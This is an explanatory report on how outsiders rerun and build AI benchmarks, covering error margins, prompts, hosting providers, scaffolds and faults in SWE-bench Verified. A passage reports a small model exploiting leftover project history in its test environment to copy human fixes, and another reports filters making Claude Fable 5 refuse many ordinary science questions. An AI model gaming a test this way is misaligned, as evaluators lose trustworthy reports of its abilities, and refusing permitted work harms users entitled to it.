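# Independent evaluation of AI models: rerunning public benchmarks, building new tests, and what makes the results trustworthy

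## Two ways to check a developer's claims about its model

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of tasks, scores its responses and reports the result, usually as a percentage. The model's developer, the company that trains and releases it, tends to publish several results on the day of release. Many come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Customers, journalists and governments rely on these results, and the developer has an obvious interest in how they turn out.

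Outside organisations check a developer's claims about its model in two main ways. They can rerun an existing benchmark under their own conditions, or they can write a new test and usually keep its questions private.

### From question to score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult chemistry, physics and biology questions with four possible answers each, is a simple example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, describes what an evaluator has to add. The evaluator writes a prompt template, the standard wording around each question, which might tell the model to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. The evaluator also chooses sampling settings. A language model picks each word partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. A short program then finds the letter in each reply and compares it with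 the answer key, and the score is the share of correct letters. Because replies vary, evaluators usually run the whole set several times and average the scores.

Some tasks require the model to act, such as fixing a bug in a large program. For these, the evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model prompts, tools and repeated steps so that it can work as an agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", explains that a model may finish a long task when the scaffold saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. Scoring is also harder, and where no program can check an answer, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge.

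Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. If they do this on the same questions they later report results for, they fit the set-up to the test. Nine national governments and the European Union warn against this in their joint guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only for the rest.

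A score also needs a margin of error. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A model that gets 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5.6 points either way. Evaluators may also choose different prompts, settings and scaffolds, so two honest runs of the same benchmark can produce different scores.

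### Who does the testing

The evaluator is the organisation that tests the model, which can be the developer itself. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish testing by the developer (first party), by contractors working to its instructions (second party), and by anyone else (third party). They argue that third parties outnumber any company's team, have a wider range of backgrounds and, most importantly, are independent, meaning that they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

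In practice that independence varies, partly because the developer controls access, and outsiders with more access depend more on the developer's goodwill. Anyone can pay to use most released models, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work. Evaluators need the developer to grant them pre-release access if they want to test a model before the public can use it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

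### What developers choose to report

Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). There is now some data on how developers choose tests.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the press releases and company blog posts for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

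Developers report results on few of the same benchmarks. Of the benchmarks in the announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two new models will often find few benchmarks on which both developers have published results.

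Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer that had wholly or partly created the test also reported its own model's score on it, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

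Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany a release, where developers report further results, including most of their safety tests. The tests that developers report may well overlap more there. Baack and colleagues also inferred a rising trend in home-made tests because 52.8% of them date from 2025, but they only studied announcements from one year, so the figure could instead reflect a preference for new benchmarks.

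The published numbers may still be accurate. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its reruns, taking one leading model per developer, most of the pairs matched closely, and it concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". The comparison covered only one heavily used benchmark, and scores on a newer or more complicated one might match less closely. Selection seems to be the larger problem, because a developer can publish only accurate scores and still leave out every test on which a rival did better.

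### Rerunning a public benchmark

A rerun directly addresses selective reporting. The evaluator puts the same questions to every model, including models whose developers never reported that benchmark, and keeps the prompt, scaffold and scoring the same. If the benchmark is public, meaning that anyone can read its tasks, other groups can repeat the run and check whether they get the same result. Rerunning is also fairly cheap, because the questions already exist and free software such as Inspect comes with many benchmarks installed.

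Publishing a benchmark's questions also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much-cited benchmark of expert-level questions. It reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. An evaluator who carefully reruns the exam can therefore still mark models against wrong answers. Developers did not seem much troubled by this. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse had published its review.

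A rerun, even an independent one, also inherits contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memory. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, and the recent problems may have been harder, but a drop from ten to zero is hard to explain unless memory played a part. Some benchmarks were exposed from the start. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private evaluation, points out that the widely used MATH benchmark consists of problems from US contests that were already on the web.

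Public benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Suppose the top model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 94. By the formula above, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so a two-point gap could easily be luck.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error, call the result *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. The imaginary test above then counts as having ten questions and scores 0.96, well within their "very high" band. They found high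 or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined.

The exact count deserves some caution. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated when a group of models does equally badly on it. A more robust finding was that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

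### Writing a new test

An evaluator-built test is a new one written by or for the evaluator, so it starts with questions that no model has seen. It can also cover something existing benchmarks neglect. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes a test of how models handle university-level mathematics posed in Spanish, made up of 105 problems with worked solutions. The team spent about $1,750 on prizes for a problem-writing event and $290 mostly on running the models, but labour was the main expense. They estimate that a similar team would need about three full-time people for three to four months, even for a small test in a field where answers are easy to mark.

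Evaluators often keep a new test's questions and answers private, from the public and ideally from developers too, so that models aren't trained on them. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where they can. But most leading commercial models run only on the developer's or a partner's computers, so the evaluator has to send every question there, and even the first use makes the test less private. Truong and colleagues note that the company can log the questions, which may then end up in later training data.

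It is also unclear how much keeping a test private extends its useful life. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to settle the question. Models that are truly improving should eventually saturate a private test anyway.

The bigger drawback of a private test is that readers can't check the results themselves, as they can with a rerun of a public benchmark. Outsiders can't go through the answers and discover that a quarter are wrong, as FutureHouse did with a public test. They also can't rerun the test without the evaluator's help, or see whether the questions suit one developer's models. Truong and colleagues worry in particular about organisations that write a private test, run it and also sell services to the companies they rank. Because readers have to trust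 whoever runs a private test, they need to know a good deal about that evaluator.

### Separate choices, and five questions

Writing a test, keeping it secret and running it are separate decisions that different organisations can make. A developer can write a benchmark and publish it for others to rerun, or an evaluator can run a secret test that somebody else wrote and paid for. A test can also be partly open and partly closed, as in contests on the data-science site Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one portion while they work and the final ranking depends on a hidden portion. AI evaluators similarly use a holdout set, which is a part of the test withheld from everyone with access to the rest. If a model does much better on questions its developer could see than on comparable hidden ones, its score on the visible questions is probably inflated.

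Truong and colleagues favour keeping a test's questions and answer key private while publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions exam, whose live questions are confidential but whose specifications and validity studies are public. Government bodies can also hold the secret questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

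With so many possible arrangements, the words "independent evaluation" tell a reader rather little. Five questions tell more:

1. Who wrote the test?
2. Who can see its questions?
3. Who ran it?
4. Who paid?
5. Who could change or block publication?

Whoever writes a test decides what counts as success, and anyone who can see the questions can train a model on them. Whoever runs the test chooses the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Money can create a conflict of interest, a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another. Past ties and non-financial ones can do the same. For example, Baack and colleagues disclose that one of them used to work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's announcements they studied. Disclosing a tie lets readers allow for it, although it doesn't remove the tie.

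Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the developer paid an outside evaluator and whether it limited what the evaluator could disclose. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Existing disclosure standards are voluntary.

Control over publication is perhaps the easiest of the five to overlook, because it leaves so little trace. An evaluator with deep access sees confidential material, and the developer may ask the evaluator to remove, or redact, some of it from the report before publication. There is often a good reason, such as an unfixed security weakness. But the redacted passage may also have been the evidence for the evaluator's conclusion, and readers can't tell from the published text alone whether it was.

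## Epoch AI's reruns: why two runs of the same test differ

Epoch AI collects the results of its reruns in an online database. Its runs of GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, show how an evaluator's choices affect a score, because the test is simple and leaves few choices to make. The test is now saturated. Vals AI, a company that also reruns benchmarks, listed a top score of 95.45% on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, in September 2026 and has stopped running the test on new models. But evaluators face the same choices, and several more, on every harder benchmark.

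Academic researchers wrote GPQA, and anyone can read it. Epoch AI runs the test and publishes the results on its own website. It funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants and donations, though commissioned work pays for some of its other projects, including a mathematics test under contract to OpenAI. For each GPQA Diamond run, Epoch AI also publishes a log of every question, reply and mark, so readers who doubt a score can check the answers. The logs are behind a CAPTCHA that keeps out bots that gather training data.

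### Prompt, temperature and scoring

Epoch AI compared how four free software packages run GPQA Diamond. All four use the same questions and answer options but add different instructions. The package from EleutherAI, a research group, includes an instruction to think step by step and by default sets the temperature to 0, so the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. OpenAI's simple-evals also includes a step-by-step instruction but sets the temperature to 0.5. Openbench, from the chip company Groq, uses almost the same wording as simple-evals but leaves out that instruction. A second OpenAI package, a script for its gpt-oss family of models with downloadable weights, also leaves it out and sets the temperature to 1.0.

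Epoch AI leaves the temperature at each developer's default and asks for step-by-step reasoning. It marks a reply correct only if it gives the right answer in the form "Answer: C". Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, because they often didn't follow the format. Vals AI's program looks for a letter in brackets, as in "answer is (C)". Each evaluator tells the model which format to use, but a reply that one marks correct could be marked wrong by the other.

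Epoch AI tested how much such choices matter by running gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant, given how few questions there are. It also noted that scores varied about as much when it kept the set-up the same.

### How much of the difference is luck

The middle of that range is 77%. The formula in the first section gives that score a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 83% and easily contains all of Epoch AI's results. An evaluator who wanted a margin of 2 points instead of 6 would need about 1,700 questions.

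This margin comes from chance in both the questions and the answers. The model might have done better or worse on another 198 questions of the same kind, and it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Running the test again reduces only the effect of chance in the answers.

An invented example shows how much repeated runs help. Suppose a model always answers 62% of the questions correctly, always gets 8% wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the others right. Its expected score is 77%. The standard error after *k* runs is √((*V* + *W*/*k*)/*n*), where *V* is the variance between questions, *W* is the average variance in the answers to a single question, and *n* is the number of questions. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177, of which *W* is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and *V* is the remaining 0.102. One run has a standard error of 3.0 points. Sixteen runs, the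 number Epoch AI usually does on this test, reduce it to 2.3 points, and after a thousand runs it would still be 2.3.

An evaluator can easily underestimate the standard error by treating the 3,168 answers from sixteen runs as answers to 3,168 separate questions. This gives 0.75 points, about a third of the correct figure. Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as the ones people typically report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40–60%.

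The right margin of error also depends on the claim. Both kinds of luck matter when the claim is about how well a model does on graduate-level science in general. If the claim is that a new prompt raised the score on these particular 198 questions, the luck in the questions doesn't matter, because both runs used the same ones. Even then, two single runs with identical settings in the invented example would differ by up to 5.4 points in 95% of cases. Epoch AI's 74–80% range is therefore not very surprising, but its experiment doesn't rule out a real effect of a few points. Averaging more runs and comparing the settings question by question would test for one more precisely.

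The same method makes comparisons between models more precise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it. Suppose model A gets 158 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 148, a gap of 5 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points and the 95% margin is 8.2, so A's lead could be luck. Now suppose we find in the logs that the models did equally well on 178 questions, and that of the other 20, 15 were answered correctly only by A and 5 only by B. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points and the margin to 4.4, so the lead is statistically significant.

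Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits Wang with showing that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. But pairing requires results for each question, and a developer's announcement with one percentage per benchmark doesn't provide them.

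### Interfaces and hosting companies

Evaluators usually send their questions to a company that runs the model, through an application programming interface (API). A developer may offer more than one, and the choice can affect scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on a programming benchmark through its newer Responses API than through the older Chat Completions API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard one on tau-bench, a test that includes customer-service tasks. Chat Completions is convenient because nearly every company accepts it. Epoch AI lists it as its usual choice for OpenAI's models, so its scores may slightly underestimate some of them.

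The choice of provider, the company that hosts the model, can matter far more. Any company with enough hardware can host a model whose weights are public, and many do. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs each. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, donated the credits for the runs on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

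Scores differed most for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that was new at the time, and by too much for luck to explain. It scored around 80% through the providers Together and Fireworks and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Epoch AI found several causes. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Mancer and AtlasCloud sometimes returned empty or cut-off replies even though the model had not reached its length limit. SiliconFlow and Cerebras cut replies off earlier than their advertised limits implied. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) to do this test properly, so Epoch AI had to drop providers with lower limits. Models also occasionally repeated part of a reply until they reached the length limit.

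Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, didn't receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same whether the evaluator asked for low, medium or high effort. This fault would have been particularly easy to miss because the replies gave no sign of an error. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a personal blog post by ndurner, reports that Artificial Analysis, another company that reruns benchmarks, measured the larger gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond and got a score 6.3 points lower through Bedrock than through the leading provider. The post adds that accuracy later improved.

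Epoch AI's experiment probably overstates the errors in published scores. Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, but it normally resolves such failures before reporting a score in its database. Resolving them takes time, and new models had more faults than established ones, even though most people want results in the first few days. An evaluator can use the developer's own API as a reference, but Epoch AI warns that it often has weaker data security, which is a problem for anyone with a private test. The programmer Simon Willison has called for a standard set of checks for providers, and OpenAI now includes a compatibility test with gpt-oss.

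### Refusals and substitute models

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, created another access problem for evaluators. Its filters screen each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a filter flags a prompt, either the model refuses it or an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Most questions in GPQA Diamond are the kind of science questions that set off the filters.

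Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 refused many questions, so Vals AI ran the tests with Opus 4.8 answering in its place when it refused. Together, the two models scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the correct answer to about 75 of the 198 questions.

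The higher score measures what a customer gets with the substitute switched on, and the lower one measures what Fable 5 is allowed to answer by itself. Neither measures how many of the blocked questions Fable 5 could have answered. The effect varies widely between tests. For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting substituted answers as failures lowered the model's overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but cut its score on SRE Bench, a test of keeping online services running, from 22.90% to 10.69%.

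A developer can also change a model's filters without changing its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored about 10 points lower than in June on the company's own software-engineering benchmark. Evaluators therefore need to give the date of a run as well as the model's name. They also need to give the reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on its index of several benchmarks, depending on which of five effort settings the model used.

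### Scaffolds on agent tests

On tests where the model has to act, the scaffold is usually the evaluator's most important choice. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, edits the code, and passes if the project's own tests then succeed. (The next section covers the benchmark's faults.) Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The Decoder reports these as percentage points, which fits the accompanying chart, where scores range from about 55% to 72%. With 500 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points.

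Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give an example with an even larger gap, from Epoch AI's earlier runs. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own scaffold. The two scaffolds were quite different, so the gap alone does not show that DeepSeek inflated its result. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly, and failed the task whenever this happened. They also note that developers prepare their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one.

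An evaluator can give every model the same scaffold or test each with the best one available, often the developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products for finding out how much a model can do. Testing each model with its best scaffold takes more engineering and is harder to reproduce, partly because the products keep changing. An evaluator who adjusts a scaffold to each model may also end up fitting it to the test. But a standard scaffold can favor one model if it happens to resemble the software that model was trained to use.

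Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the standard scaffold as a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. The scaffold offers a command line and, as a compromise, both an Anthropic-style file editor and an OpenAI-style editing tool, so that neither company's models have to work with unfamiliar tools. Since February 2026, Epoch AI has also published results from Claude Code and Codex, labelled separately.

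That month Epoch AI also overhauled the standard scaffold, and scores rose significantly. It gave the test a new version number, reran important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Without those steps, readers could have mistaken better testing software for progress in the models.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran all models in one scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro, a similar but separate benchmark. It first checked its set-up by running GPT-5.4 in Codex and reproducing OpenAI's published numbers, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Matching a known score under the developer's conditions makes a different score under the evaluator's own conditions much easier to interpret.

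The agent's computer environment usually matters less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 bugs because they don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 would change another evaluator's score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. But a careless set-up can still ruin a result. The Decoder reports that the small model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the test environment apparently still contained the projects' later history, and the model copied the human fixes from it. Epoch AI deletes that history before each run and cuts off internet access.

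### What a failed rerun can show

When a rerun scores lower than the developer reported, outsiders have reason to ask for the prompt, the settings and the model. The lower score alone isn't evidence of dishonesty, because it has so many possible causes. The case of Reflection 70B in 2024 shows how much outsiders can learn by asking.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama model that he said he had trained to notice and correct its own mistakes. His published scores rivalled those of the leading commercial models. He had released the weights, so other people could test it, and within days Artificial Analysis reported that it did worse than Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and offered some testers a private API. The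 model behind the API did better, but not as well as he had announced.

The private API made the check much weaker because testers could no longer tell which model was answering. Users found signs that the API was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude, but Sahil Chaudhary, who had worked on the model with Shumer, denied this. In October he published his own review, in which he attributed inflated results on two mathematics benchmarks to a bug in the scoring code. Shumer had apologised by then. The reruns showed fairly quickly that the released model did not perform as announced, but not whether anyone had meant to deceive.

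Large developers' scores have held up better, at least on GPQA Diamond. The comparison in the first section covered eight models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch AI's by 2.8 points, the largest excess. Mistral hadn't published a score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed.

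This comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations and weaker evidence against small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, exaggerations below about 4 to 6 points would have gone undetected. Developers' own scores were higher than Epoch AI's in six of seven cases, and averaged a little over a point higher across all seven. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight, so this may be luck. It could also mean that developers know which settings suit their models, which would not be surprising or dishonest.

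At least one model outside that comparison had a larger gap. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Vals AI lists the latest version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.34%. Epoch AI blames different settings, but couldn't find the exact cause because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

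Developers also change their own methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs when it reports GPQA, which should affect only the precision of the score. OpenAI made a more important change on AIME, the school mathematics test. It had used majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts. This can raise a score considerably. OpenAI used 64 attempts per question for o1 and 8 for o3, and later seems to have dropped the method and let the model use tools. An evaluator can remove such differences by rerunning old and new models in the same way.

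### What reruns cost

A single multiple-choice test is still cheap to run. Vals AI publishes the number of tokens each model uses on GPQA Diamond, which allows a rough estimate of the cost. Fable 5.1 used about 5,280 tokens per question, and Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens. One run through all 198 questions costs at most about $52, and sixteen runs cost at most about $840. The larger gpt-oss model used twice as many tokens, but a run costs about $1.30 because its price per token is much lower.

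Running a whole suite on a leading reasoning model costs far more, and the price has risen quickly. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Artificial Analysis paid $859 to run its suite on GPT-5.1, $1,201 on Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 on Claude Opus 4.5, all models from late 2025. In June 2026, a full run cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. About $2,200 of the Fable 5 bill went on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

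Newer tests have pushed costs up further. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 at its second-highest effort setting cost $2.72 per task on Artificial Analysis' suite at the time. For version 5.0 of the suite, which relies more on long agent tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists $10.85 per task at the same setting and $4.47 at the lowest. Testing the model became about four times as expensive per task because the tasks changed, not because the model's price rose. A single benchmark can also be expensive. Vals AI spent $1,481 running Fable 5.1 on five tasks in AI research and development.

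Evaluators have found ways to save money on question-and-answer tests. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one study of HELM, a large Stanford benchmark suite, cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. This is possible because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the differences between models. On agent tests, the best reductions so far are only two- to three-and-a-half-fold, because each task takes many steps and results vary more from one attempt to the next.

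That variation makes repeated runs more necessary just as they become hard to afford. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine agent benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. It argues that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists are now often limited by money rather than technical skill, and proposes that evaluators publish full logs in a shared format so that others don't have to pay for the same run again. By April 2026 the leaderboard's team had paused tests of new models to work on making its results more reliable.

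## SWE-bench Verified: when rerunning a public benchmark stops being informative

Epoch AI's reruns of SWE-bench Verified are about as careful as reruns get. But in February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. Its main complaints were about the tasks and the tests used to grade solutions. Every rerun uses the same tasks and tests, so these complaints apply to careful reruns too.

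### A real bug and hidden tests

Academic researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected 2,294 issues, many of them bug reports, that programmers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets only the issue's text and the code from just before the fix.

SWE-bench Verified grades the model's work with tests, which are small programs that came with the original fix. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after, and are there to catch a fix that breaks something else. The model's fix must pass all the tests, which the model isn't shown.

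Hidden tests are fair only if they accept any correct fix, and many of the original ones didn't. In one task, a user reports that the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the SWE-bench team tried to fix this. They had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people rating each one. OpenAI dropped every task in which at least one rater found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had fewer hard tasks, which explains some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar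 difficulty.

Developers soon adopted SWE-bench Verified as a common measure of programming skill. Its tasks came from real work, professionals had screened them, and a computer could mark the answers. OpenAI also used the results in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to judge how far its models could act on their own. OpenAI warned from the start that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

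### 477, 489 or 500 tasks

Academics wrote the tasks, OpenAI filtered them, and anyone can read both the tasks and the fixes. Each developer chose its own set-up, ran the test on its own models, paid for the run and decided whether to publish the score.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode. It seems to have kept this setup through Claude Opus 4.5, for which it averaged five runs. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos it went back to five runs, now at the highest reasoning effort. In the table Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores were comparable with each other.

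Where it gave details, OpenAI used the same 477 of the 500 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four runs. Epoch AI attributes the missing 23 tasks to infrastructure problems. Google said little about its method for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3, it averaged ten runs with its own set of three tools, apparently on all 500.

Leaving out tasks can shift a score slightly. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score 76.3% on the full set if it failed the other 23, and 80.9% if it solved them all. New tools or a different reasoning setting can have a larger effect, as Epoch AI found when it compared scaffolds. By early 2026 even the smaller effects were a problem, because the best reported score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

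Scores on newer programming benchmarks have the same weakness. After Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in one week, Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish these scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The slow progress led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

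In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working solution fails if its function has another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

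The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, partly because three people had already screened every task. OpenAI's higher figure seems more reliable because OpenAI audited tasks that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are easiest to find. If the faulty tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

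Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This knowledge gave the model an unfair advantage, even if it came from Django's public release notes and not from the benchmark.

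OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the fix for each task and up to 15 turns to elicit details from the other model, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models recalled details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce parts of its description and the corrected line of code. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from code that the fix had deleted.

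The example for GPT-5.2 is weaker, because the hint it received explained what the fix had to achieve. OpenAI also didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how much recall had raised its score. The 31 near-impossible tasks give a rough idea, since they make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. However, GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by a lucky guess.

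### What a careful rerun leaves in place

An independent rerun could remove all the differences in set-up. The SWE-bench team's website already lists models all run with the same minimal scaffold. A careful evaluator can also repair test machines that make correct fixes fail and, like Epoch AI, delete the project's later history.

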